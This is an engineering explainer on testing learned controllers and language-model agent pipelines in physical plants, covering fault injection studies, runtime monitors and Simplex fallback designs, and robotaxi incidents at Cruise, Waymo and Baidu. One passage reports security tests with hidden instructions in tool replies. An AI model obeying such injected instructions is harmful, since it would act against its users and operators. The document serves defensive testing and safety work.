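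A simulation is useful as a check only if its prediction differs from the language model's own. In one example from the heater experiment, the model overestimated the temperature after 30 seconds by 3.3 degrees. But the simulation can be wrong too, and the published tests could hardly reveal this. In the reactor test environment released by Vyas and colleagues, the same simulation serves as both the plant and the digital twin, so the validator's forecast comes from the same equations that determine the outcome. Testers should deliberately make the two differ, for instance by giving the plant weaker cooling than the twin or a valve that sticks, and measure how large the difference must be before the validator passes a bad plan.

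The model and the validator can also share an error. In Vyas and colleagues' design, both use the same database of plant knowledge. If the database lacks the rule that a pump must not run against a closed valve, the model may propose running one that way, and a symbolic validator will approve it. The validator's rules should therefore come from the hazard analysis, and someone who did not write the database should compare them with the plant's real interlocks.

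These tests have to continue after the agents are in use. Vyas and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version with every decision and replaying a set of recorded faults after each update. The new model passes if the validator accepts its plans, whatever their wording. This replay can't detect errors in the validator, so the test set should also include the known bad plans.

Testers should also check what the pipeline does when the validator rejects every action. Gill and colleagues write that a safety system takes over when the agents run out of retries, but in their printed algorithm, the step labeled as a fallback sends the last rejected action to the plant. A single run of this test would have exposed the discrepancy.

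## What does fault injection reveal?

The faulty fallback step in Gill and colleagues' algorithm runs only after every retry has failed, so it might never run in months of normal operation. In fault injection, an engineer deliberately triggers such steps by introducing an error into a component, signal or message, then watches how the rest of the loop responds.

### What an experiment consists of

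An engineer defines an injected fault by its type, place, start and duration. In the cruise control car, the radar's gap reading might freeze for 2 seconds, starting 12 seconds into the run, just as the car ahead brakes. The engineer also runs the same scenario without the fault, which is called the reference run or golden run. Comparing the two runs gives one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens in the run with the fault |
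|---|---|
| Masked | The plant behaves as in the reference run, within a stated tolerance |
| Degraded | The plant behaves worse but meets its safety requirements, and no check reacts |
| Detected | A check reacts in time, and the plant meets its safety requirements |
| Hazardous | The loop breaks a safety requirement, even if an alarm sounds too late |

Detection coverage is the share of faults with an effect that the loop detects in time:

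coverage = detected / (degraded + detected + hazardous).

Suppose an engineer injects 1,000 faults into a control loop, of which 700 are masked, 60 degraded, 230 detected and 10 hazardous. Coverage, the share of unmasked faults that were detected, is 230/300, or 77%. A developer who also counted the masked faults as successes could report 930/1,000, or 93%, for the same loop.

Coverage also depends on the mix of faults. If a check catches 99% of lost messages and 25% of incomplete ones, a test with equal numbers of each gives 62% coverage. In a plant where 95% of faults are lost messages, coverage is 95%, and in one where 95% are incomplete messages, it is 29%. To predict how the loop will perform in service, the engineer has to weight each type of fault by how often it occurs there.

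### False readings and late commands

Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch (2025) express sensor faults as changes to the healthy signal h(t) in *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*. The two-neuron cruise controller from the discussion of proofs shows the effects of four of these faults. At each step, the controller removes half of the measured deviation from the intended gap, and the requirement allows a deviation of 2 metres. In this example, the controller runs ten times a second and the fault starts when the deviation is 0.2 metres.

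| Fault | Reading the controller gets | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | A constant b | With b = 0.2 metres, the deviation passes 2 metres after 2.3 seconds |
| Biased | h(t) + b | With b = 0.5 metres, the car settles half a metre from its intended gap |
| Delayed | h(t − τ) | With a delay of one or two control periods it recovers, but with three it swings ever wider |
| Missing | Nothing, or zero | If the software treats zero as "no deviation", the car stops correcting |

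When the fault starts and how long it lasts also matter. If the reading freezes when the deviation is exactly zero, the car keeps the right gap, which masks the fault until the car ahead changes speed. If the reading freezes at 0.2 metres but recovers after a second, the deviation reaches only 0.8 metres and then shrinks.

The effect of a missing reading depends on what the software puts in its place. If the software repeats the last value, the controller receives a frozen reading. If it fills in zero metres as the distance to the vehicle ahead, the controller may respond as if a crash were imminent and brake hard on an empty motorway.

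The effects of these faults are harder to predict in a learned controller. If the gap reading freezes while the measured relative speed keeps changing, the network receives a combination that can't occur on a real road. The training data probably contain nothing like it, so the network's good behaviour on normal data is weak evidence of how it will respond.

Actuators can also stick, respond late or miss a command. The sensors are still accurate, so a check can compare the command with the plant's response and detect, for instance, that the car isn't slowing although the controller has commanded full braking. A missed deadline has a similar effect to a delayed reading. If the network takes 0.15 seconds to compute a command that is due every 0.1 seconds, the car keeps following the old one.

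### A flipped bit

Radiation or a hardware defect can flip a single bit in a computer's memory. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that scale it by a power of two, and 23 fraction bits. Depending on which bit flips, a network weight of 0.5 can barely change or become enormous.

| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
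| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 3 × 10^−20 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10^38 |

In a weight of 0.5 stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, the lowest fraction bit is worth 2^−24, or about 6 in 100 million. The stored exponent is 126, which represents 2^(126 − 127). Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 128 to the stored exponent, so the weight becomes 2^(254 − 127) = 2^127.

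The enormous weight is the easiest to catch. If all the trained weights lie between −10 and 10, a range check finds it. The same check would miss a change from 0.5 to −0.5, although the reversed sign could make the car steer the wrong way. A checksum of all the stored weights would reveal either change.

A flipped bit in a stored weight affects every command until the program reloads the weights, while a flipped bit in a calculation may affect only one command. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits in the data it stores, but not errors that arise during a calculation.

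### Choosing faults that matter

Most random faults do no harm, so an engineer can spend weeks injecting them and learn little. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced guided injection for complete driving systems. They tested NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo in simulation with a tool called DriveFI. It measures safety as the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop. The method has four steps:

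1. DriveFI records a reference run without faults.
2. For each moment of the run and each possible fault, a statistical model predicts the car's motion one step later.
3. DriveFI selects the faults that would turn a positive safety margin into a zero or negative one.
4. It injects the selected faults one at a time and simulates what happens.

In one example, a car was accelerating on a motorway when another vehicle moved into its lane, cutting the margin from 20 metres to 2. DriveFI then injected a fault that raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed. The same fault might well not have caused a crash with the original margin.

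Jha and colleagues listed 98,400 possible faults, which would have taken 615 days to simulate. DriveFI selected 561 of them in under four hours, and 460 of those proved hazardous. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 moments in the driving scenarios. Injecting 5,000 random faults over several weeks caused no hazards. Some made the computer crash or hang, and about 2% of the single-bit flips led to a wrong actuator command, but the software always recovered from these. It recalculates its commands many times a second and smooths them, so a brief error has little time to affect the vehicle.

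Jha and colleagues report a 3,690-fold speedup, which is 615 days divided by four hours. The four hours probably cover only selecting the faults. Simulating 561 faults at nine minutes each would take another 84 hours, reducing the speedup to about 170-fold.

The comparison with random injection is also less direct than it looks. If the 5,000 random faults had come evenly from the list of 98,400, about 23 should have been among the 460 hazardous ones. None were, which suggests that the random faults were milder on the whole. They included bit flips in the processor, which the loop usually masks.

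DriveFI is a directed search, so it can't show how often faults cause harm. But by the 3/n rule, the random injections show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.06% of faults drawn the same way are hazardous.

### Driving software on real hardware

More recent experiments run the software on the computer that would control the vehicle. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, connected a simulated road to a small NVIDIA computer running the driving software, which processed camera images ten times a second. They then dropped some of the images. For a system with separate perception, planning and control programs, the success rates were:

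| Manoeuvre | 1% of images dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

An engineer who tested only vehicle following would conclude that the system tolerates missing images well. The success rates don't show whether a failed overtaking attempt ended in a crash or was abandoned.

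Yuan and Kurdahi also trained a language model to write scenarios that reproduce the effects of such faults, which they estimate cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. The generated tests showed the same trends as the real faults but overestimated the success rate in the hardest case. For overtaking with 10% of images dropped, the success rate was 62.3% in the generated tests and 54.6% with the real fault.

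Abboush and colleagues used a language model for a narrower task. The model read written safety requirements and named the sensors to disturb, while the engineer chose when to disturb them. Their rig connected a simulated petrol engine and vehicle to a real control unit, and no neural network drove the vehicle. GPT-4o scored 97.5% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong choices. The score doesn't measure how many dangerous faults the method finds, and the task was fairly easy. For example, one requirement mentions uncertain "vehicle velocity data", and the right answer is the speed sensor.

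Individual runs can show how a fault's effect changes over time. When Abboush and colleagues delayed the accelerator pedal's signal, the system compensated for the first 120 seconds of the drive and would have passed a test that ended there. Between 175 and 375 seconds, the same fault caused unacceptable errors in engine speed.

### Faults inside an agent pipeline

An agent pipeline depends on more than sensors and actuators, so testers can inject faults in more places. In each place, the error can be obvious or believable.

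| Place | An obvious error | A believable error |
|---|---|---|
| Tool reply | The plant simulator times out | The simulator returns the result for another reactor |
| Data | The temperature field is empty | Last week's temperature appears as the current one |
| Plan | A command has no target | A command names the wrong valve |
| Message between agents | The message never arrives | The message arrives without its last two warnings |
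| Memory | The stored notes won't open | An old note says that the valve is already shut |

Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail as part of their robustness score, but other studies compare kinds of failure. In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo put a fault injector between an agent and tools such as a calculator. The five tasks were simple, such as splitting a restaurant bill. Three OpenAI models attempted each task three times with each of five faults, for 45 runs per fault.

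| Fault in the tool | Correct answer | Wrong answer without warning | Timeout or error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool unreachable | 31 | 9 | 5 |
| No reply at all | 15 | 2 | 28 |
| Obviously garbled reply | 37 | 7 | 1 |
| Slightly wrong reply | 20 | 24 | 1 |

Slightly wrong replies led to more than three times as many silent errors as garbled ones. (Iannillo's text gives 26 silent errors for this fault, but the results by model add up to 24.)

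These results may overstate how well the agents handle faults. When a tool did not reply and the agent still got the right answer, it had solved the problem without the tool. A language model can calculate a 15% tip by itself, but it needs a sensor reading to determine a reactor's temperature. Slow replies did no harm because each run had a limit of 60 seconds, which is too long for many plants.

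In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) tested the same contrast with more kinds of fault. Their tool records an agent's run and all its tool replies, then reruns the agent with one reply changed. A third run repeats the fault with a possible fix applied. They tested five configurations on twelve types of fault, with ten scenarios each. Four types were tool errors: timeouts, error codes, refused permissions and renamed fields. Another four were faulty data that arrived without an error: outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results. An agent passed if it reported the problem and didn't make up an answer or trust the faulty data.

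| Configuration | Tool errors passed | Faulty data passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, calling tools directly | 40 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning between steps | 40 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Total | 184 of 200 | 95 of 200 |

Faulty data did more harm in every configuration. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three configurations presented it as current, although the reply included the year.

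There were exceptions, such as Llama, which passed only 3 of 10 timeouts but 7 of 10 cases of contradictory data. The two groups of scenarios may also differ in difficulty, since Mazumder and Lia wrote the faulty-data cases themselves and adapted most of the tool errors from an earlier benchmark. They ask readers to treat the finding as a hypothesis. Iannillo's similar results make it more credible.

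The fixes also worked better on tool errors than on outdated data. When the software automatically retried failed calls, Llama passed all ten timeout tests. Passes on outdated data stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 with every fix tried, because the software had no signal that a retry was needed. With all the fixes applied together, Llama passed only 6 of the 10 timeout tests, so engineers need to test fixes in combination too.

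The remaining four types were security attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's reply. Agents passed 184 of the 200 tests of these attacks, the same number as for tool errors.

### A rejected plan and a dropped block

In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) injected faults into plans as well as sensing and movement. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a block and put it in a target zone. The language model Llama 3 planned 75 episodes and a fixed script planned another 75, with the same starting positions and random seeds. The script succeeded in 64% of its episodes and the language model in 44%.

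The whole difference comes from the 15 pairs of episodes in which Joy corrupted the planner's output. The language model writes its plan as structured text, and a format checker rejected that text in all 15 episodes, so the arm never moved. The script hands its plan directly to the controller, so this fault could not affect it. In the other 60 pairs, both planners succeeded in the same 33.

Joy concludes that the gap comes from the format check, not the model's reasoning. The data support this, but the experiment could hardly have revealed weak reasoning. The model planned before the arm moved, so it could not react when the block slipped. The same random draw also decided whether the block slipped for both planners.

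A success rate is also a poor measure of safety here. A corrupted plan that stops before the arm moves counts as a failed task even though the fault was detected. When Joy shifted the commanded positions out of the arm's reach, both planners failed every time, but the safety monitor recorded incidents at all three severities with the language model's plans and only at the highest severity with the script's.

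Two of the faults Joy injected did not take effect as specified. He requested sensor delays of 0.56 to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator stored only half a second of history, so all three settings gave the same delay. The stale position was 2.5 centimetres off, which was within the gripper's tolerance, and every attempt succeeded. At the lowest setting, the injector was meant to corrupt a plan 46% of the time, yet all five of the language model's episodes failed. If the injector had followed that setting, all five would have failed only about 2% of the time. Testers should log both the fault they requested and the fault that took effect.

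### Messages between agents

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scheduled 16,200 message faults in teams of language-model agents. They checked whether each fault took effect and analyzed the 15,882 that did. The 100 tasks included online shopping, website administration and software repair. About 80% of the runs with a fault failed.

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the agents continue without an immediate rejection or stop, and the task later fails. The share of silent failures depended strongly on which fault was injected.

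| Message fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or late | 0% |

A lost message is easy to notice because the next agent has nothing to work on, but an incomplete message can look normal. These figures cover only the 8,335 failures with complete detection records.

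The 80% failure rate probably overstates how often the agents got the answer wrong, because some tasks also required complete supporting evidence. For example, one run with a correct final answer counted as a failure because three evidence fields were missing.

The agents' layout mattered far more than the choice of model. In two of the three layouts, the evidence had only one path to the final decision, and about 3% of the runs with a fault succeeded. The third layout also sent a copy of the evidence directly to the agent that made the decision, and 53% of its runs with a fault succeeded. However, the second path mostly prevented failures that were easy to notice. Silent failures occurred in 17.6% of runs with a single chain of agents and 16.6% with the extra path.

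A lost message did less harm when the agents had another chance to get the information. In one set of 110 website administration runs, an observation from the website was lost. The agent later received another observation in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later observation failed. A control loop has a similar advantage because a new measurement soon replaces a lost one, but this doesn't help when a sensor is frozen or biased, since its next reading is wrong too.

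### Catching a believable false reading

An obvious error can trigger a fallback automatically. For example, a timer can hand control to a simpler controller if the radar sends nothing for 0.3 seconds. To detect a false reading that looks normal, the system has to compare it with another source of information.

Physical limits are one such source. A 50-kilowatt heater can warm a tonne of water by only about 0.7 °C a minute, so a thermometer that shows a rise of 5 °C in a minute must be wrong. In the car, if the radar measures a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the gap must shrink by 5 metres in a second, so a frozen gap reading conflicts with the radar almost at once.

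These checks miss slow errors. A thermometer that drifts by 0.1 °C a minute stays within the tank's physical limit, but after an hour it is off by 6 °C. A second thermometer would reveal the drift, though not which of the two is wrong. With three thermometers, the controller can use the middle reading.

Sensors always disagree slightly, so the alarm needs a threshold. Suppose it sounds when two thermometers differ by more than 2 degrees. If one of them is accurate, the other can be wrong by up to 2 degrees without setting off the alarm. The engineer can allow for this by setting the plant's temperature limit 2 degrees lower.

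Redundancy works only if the same fault can't affect every source. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, agents fetched new evidence whenever a check rejected what they had received. With a single path, refetching rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first message, but none when it also affected the replacements. Sending another copy of the corrupted evidence didn't help either, because it contained the same error.

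In Vyas and colleagues' recovery pipeline, the planner and the validator rely on the same sensors. Suppose a reactor must stay below 90 °C and its thermometer reads 5 degrees low. A plan that peaks at 88 °C in the simulation could then peak at about 93 °C in the reactor. A safety system with its own thermometer could still stop the plan.

### When the reference run varies too

If a controller does exactly the same thing every time, any difference from the reference run is due to the fault. A language-model agent may act differently from one run to the next even without a fault, so a difference from the reference run doesn't show that the fault caused it.

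An agent that handles a certain plant upset in 90% of runs will sometimes fail after a fault is injected, even if the fault has no effect. If the runs are independent, the reference run will succeed and the run with the fault will fail in 9% of pairs (0.9 × 0.1). A tester with a single such pair might blame the fault. Over many pairs, the reference run alone will fail about as often as the run with the fault alone, so the tester should compare the two counts.

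Suppose a different fault lowers the success rate to 80%. In 100 pairs, the tester can expect about 18 in which only the reference run succeeds and 8 in which only the run with the fault does. This split suggests that the fault is harmful but isn't conclusive, because a harmless fault would split 26 disagreeing pairs at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. With 200 pairs and a split of 36 to 16, that probability drops below 1%.

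Pairing works best when the two runs share as much as possible, such as the starting state, the sensor noise and the random seed. AgentCheck also replays the recorded tool replies, so only the model can vary until the agent makes a different call. Some variation remains even with the temperature at zero. Mazumder and Lia got identical verdicts when they repeated 36 scenarios, but Llama passed 77 of the 120 scenarios in the main comparison and 72 when they reran it as a baseline for the fixes.

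The choice of measure can also make a harmless fault look damaging. Zhou and colleagues ran every combination three times and matched each run with a fault to a clean one. One of their measures takes the cases where the clean run succeeded and reports the share that failed with the fault. For the agent with a 90% success rate, a harmless fault would score 10%, because the agent fails that often without it. This hardly affects their results for the single-path layouts, where the measured loss was about 97%, but it could mislead a tester looking for a small effect.

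### Are the injected faults realistic?

An injected fault may not resemble anything that happens in service. Zhou and colleagues compared faults in the network with what the agents received. In 36% of 3,600 runs with a network fault, they recorded no visible effect on the messages. Corrupted data packets never led an agent to accept altered content, presumably because network software detects damaged packets and resends them. A test that rewrites a message therefore represents a software bug or another agent's mistake better than a bad cable.

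The duration of injected faults can also be unrealistic. Iannillo's faults last for the whole run, so calling the tool again can't help. Mazumder and Lia change a single reply, which partly explains why automatic retries worked so well for Llama. Real outages can last for seconds or hours. Several can also happen together, as when a power cut disables multiple sensors, but AgentCheck injects only one fault at a time.

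Engineers can base the mix of injected sensor and valve faults on maintenance records. Agent pipelines are too new in plants to have comparable records, so nobody knows how often they receive incomplete messages or outdated data. The published pass rates can therefore show which faults an agent handles badly, but not how often it would fail in service.

None of the four agent studies used a physical plant. Joy used a simulated arm, and the other three (Iannillo; Zhou and colleagues; Mazumder and Lia) used software tasks. Time is one likely reason, since as many runs as Zhou and colleagues analysed would take 110 days on a single rig at ten minutes each. A false temperature reading could also damage a real reactor, which is worse than the wrong answer that a false population figure produces in a software task.

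But software tasks usually wait for the agent. In AgentCheck, an agent that hits a timeout passes if it reports the problem and stops. A reactor would keep heating up after the report, so the test would also have to check that something else takes control in time. Testers could run this test without risk on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, where the simulated reactor runs in real time.

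## What is a safe state, and how is the fallback tested?

When an agent fails, the fallback must bring the plant to a safe state, meaning one the plant can stay in with acceptable risk. Which states are safe depends on the plant.

| Plant | Usual safe state | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Metal press | Stopped, with the ram held in place | The brake |
| Car | Stopped, out of the way of traffic | Brakes and steering, for several seconds |
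| Aircraft | On the ground | Flight controls, until it has landed |
| Chemical reactor | Feed shut off, contents cool | Cooling, until the reaction has died down |
| Mine-inspection drone | Landed where it started | Navigation and motors, for the flight back |

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes a case study of a drone that flies underground. It has no GPS there and can lose its signal, so it has to retrace its path and land without help.

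Engineers call a system fail-safe if it can safely stop after a failure, and fail-operational if it must keep working. A fail-safe press needs only a brake that engages when the power goes off. A fail-operational aircraft needs a backup that can do the controller's job, though perhaps less well. A reactor needs both approaches because it can safely stop production but must keep cooling.

The best available state also depends on what still works. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ranked its cars' malfunctions by how much driving ability remained, according to reports it filed with its California regulator (Cruise, 2024). A car with a moderate malfunction would pull over. One that had lost part of its main driving system would slow gradually while steering out of places such as junctions, and one that had lost all of it would stop in its lane.

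A stopped car may not be able to remain in a safe state for long. Clark (2026) reports in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* that some robotaxis sat in holiday traffic until their batteries ran out.

### The Simplex arrangement

The standard way to combine a learned controller with a fallback is the Simplex architecture. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a monitor, a switch and a simpler fallback controller. At every control period:

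1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out where that command could take the plant before the next check.
3. If the fallback could still keep the plant safe from all of those states, the switch passes the command on.
4. Otherwise the switch gives control to the fallback, which brings the plant to a safe state.

The fallback can be simpler than the learned controller because it doesn't have to do the same job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system for avoiding crashes into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, which is much easier to verify than the controller it replaces.

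The arrangement works only if the switch happens while the fallback can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and recoverable if it is admissible and the fallback can keep the plant in recoverable states from then on.

A car travelling at 15 metres per second whose fallback brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 15²/(2 × 4), or about 28 metres, to stop. If the car is 20 metres from a stationary obstacle, its state is admissible but not recoverable.

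The monitor therefore has to act before the car reaches the edge of the recoverable set. A common rule is to shrink the set by the furthest the state could move between two checks. The margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. If the learned controller can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car can cover 1.5 metres between checks and add 0.8 metres to its stopping distance. The monitor must therefore switch when the margin falls below about 2.3 metres, even if switching takes no time.

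Other monitors compute the reachable set while the plant runs. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the fallback takes over if the car's reachable set overlaps with an obstacle or with another vehicle's reachable set. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the fallback with checks during operation, so the fallback can itself be a neural network. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

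### Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

A switch is abrupt, because the learned controller has full control until the fallback takes over. A barrier-function filter leaves the learned controller in place and replaces any unsafe command with the closest safe one. It determines which commands are safe using a barrier function, the kind of certificate described in the discussion of proofs.

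In the car, the filter could require that the margin shrink no faster, in metres per second, than its current size in metres. At a speed of 15 metres per second, this rule gives the following acceleration limits, where negative values mean braking.

| Margin | Highest acceleration allowed (metres per second squared) |
|---|---|
| 22.5 metres | 2 |
| 15 metres | 0 |
| 7.5 metres | −2 |
| 0 metres | −4 |

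With a margin of 7.5 metres, the filter leaves a proposal to brake at 3 unchanged but replaces a proposal to hold the speed with braking at 2. The car slows earlier and more gently than it would with a switch. But a filter needs an accurate model of the brakes, and sometimes no command satisfies every limit. If a lorry is close behind, the braking needed to avoid the obstacle may violate the limit that protects against a rear-end collision. The engineer has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

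### How much time does the fallback have?

The car keeps moving while the system detects a hazard and switches. If this takes T seconds at a steady speed v, and the fallback brakes at b, the distance needed is

vT + v²/(2b).

With T = 0.5 seconds, the car needs 7.5 + 28.1, or about 36 metres. With T = 3 seconds, it needs 45 + 28.1, or about 73 metres, more than twice as much with the same brakes.

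This formula assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay, but the learned controller is still driving then and could be accelerating.

| Time to detect and switch | Distance needed at steady speed | Distance needed if accelerating at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 36 m | 40 m |
| 1 s | 43 m | 52 m |
| 3 s | 73 m | 109 m |

An engineer can turn the formula round to get a time budget. If the sensors can first detect an obstacle at distance d, the system has at most

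T = (d − v²/(2b)) / v

seconds. For an obstacle first detectable at 50 metres, this is (50 − 28.1)/15, or 1.46 seconds. If the car may be accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the budget is only 0.92 seconds.

The time budget has to cover the whole chain from sensing to full braking. For example, reading the sensor could take 0.1 seconds, confirming the hazard 0.2, deciding and switching 0.1, and building up full brake pressure 0.3, for a total of 0.7 seconds. A test should use the real hardware and measure the time from when the obstacle becomes detectable to when the car brakes at full strength. The slowest runs matter more than the average. If 299 independent runs all take less than 0.92 seconds, the rule for clean runs gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs take longer.

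### The test programme

**Missed and false alarms.** The tester puts the plant in states that call for a switch and counts how often the monitor misses them. The tester also counts how often the monitor switches needlessly during normal operation. Even a very low false-alarm rate can matter. If a monitor checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, each car stops needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that is about 360 needless stops a day. Requiring three alarms in a row would prevent most of these if the errors are independent, but it delays the switch by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 54 km/h travels 3 metres.

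Ordinary driving rarely reaches the edge of the recoverable set, so the tester has to start runs just inside it. The tester should replace the learned controller with a program that always gives the most dangerous command it can, because the fallback must cope with whatever it receives. The runs should also include the heaviest load, the most worn brakes and the slowest switch to the fallback that the design allows.

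**Repeated switching.** After the fallback slows the car, the learned controller may take over and accelerate, which makes the monitor switch to the fallback again. Two controllers that are each stable can be unstable when they alternate. Suppose one controller turns the errors (p, q) into (2q, 0) and the other turns them into (0, 2p). Either one alone removes both errors within two steps. But if they alternate, an error of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), and keeps doubling. A common remedy is to require a much larger margin for switching back to the learned controller than for switching away from it, and a minimum time between switches.

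**Common-cause failures.** *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the monitor and the fallback must run correctly. If all three share a computer, a crash can stop them all, and if they share a radar, a frozen reading can mislead them all. The tester should disable each shared part in turn, including the power supply, the clock and the network, and check that the plant still reaches a safe state.

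**Human takeover.** A person may be too slow to serve as the fallback. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, puts a driver's typical reaction time to an unexpected hazard at night at 2 to 3 seconds. A remote operator also has to connect and understand the scene. The test has to include many requests at once. Suppose 20 operators take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. A test with one car would measure a delay of 30 seconds. But if 60 requests a minute arrive for half an hour, 600 cars are waiting at the end, and the last one waits another 15 minutes.

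**Return to normal operation.** In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently after a switch. Phan, Grosu and colleagues found relatively little work on switching back in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019). The decision module in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control once the plant is safe and stable. A test should also check that the original fault has gone and that the learned controller isn't acting on old measurements. An intermittent fault that disappears just long enough to allow a return is a good test case.

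### Cruise: a second manoeuvre after the crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

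Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Its report, part of the Cruise filing, attributes the second movement to the software wrongly locating the impact with the pedestrian at the side of the car instead of the front. The software therefore chose a pullover, whereas a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the software to reject that position. The car stopped only after differences in wheel rotation put it into a degraded state, so a response to a different problem limited the harm. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

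Stopping was the right response here, and the fallback made things worse by moving the car to what was meant to be a safer place. Cruise called that goal a "minimal risk condition", a standard industry term. Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stopped condition, which may not have the lowest possible risk. He argues that after a collision, a car should wait briefly for remote assistance and should not move until it knows where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone under the car. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car had already begun pulling over.

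The crash also shows how little time a monitor can have. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid it, which was when the pedestrian landed in its lane. The robotaxi sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before the impact. A monitor that reacted only to people in the robotaxi's own lane would have had no time to spare. But another car had hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, in view of the robotaxi's cameras. A monitor that treated that first collision as a reason to brake would have had about 2.1 seconds before it had to brake. Exponent still writes in its summary that the robotaxi's collision may have been unavoidable, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation. Koopman concludes that the robotaxi could have stopped in time.

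### Waymo: too many cars waiting at once

A power cut on 20 December 2025 turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a remote worker's confirmation and wait for it before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

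Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all the stops were at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic. The requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

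Waiting for confirmation is reasonable for one car at one junction, but when hundreds of cars do it, they can block the streets, including for emergency vehicles. Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) reports that, at a city hearing, officials said people had to move more than 60 cars by hand, and a fire chief described one car encroaching on an emergency scene.

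The power cut made the cars need more help and may also have made that help harder to reach. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks, although Waymo attributes the difficulty to the backlog. Simulating a single car at a dark signal would have revealed neither problem.

Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests and can notify its cars that a region has lost power, so that they request fewer confirmations. Safety now depends less on the remote staff and more on the driving software, which therefore needs more testing than before at junctions where the traffic lights are out.

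Koopman wants cars to wait for remote help after a collision, while Waymo wants them to request it less often at traffic signals that have lost power. These positions are compatible because hundreds of cars rarely have collisions at the same time, but a power cut affects many cars at once. Waiting is a reasonable fallback only if the remote staff can answer all the cars that may be waiting at the same time.

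Stopping was more dangerous on an expressway in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped. Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, though *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars being hit from behind. The cause is much less well documented than in San Francisco. Police blamed a "system malfunction", and EVMagz reports a claim by unnamed industry insiders that the cars may have stopped as a built-in safety response, in which case the fallback put passengers in danger even though it worked as designed.

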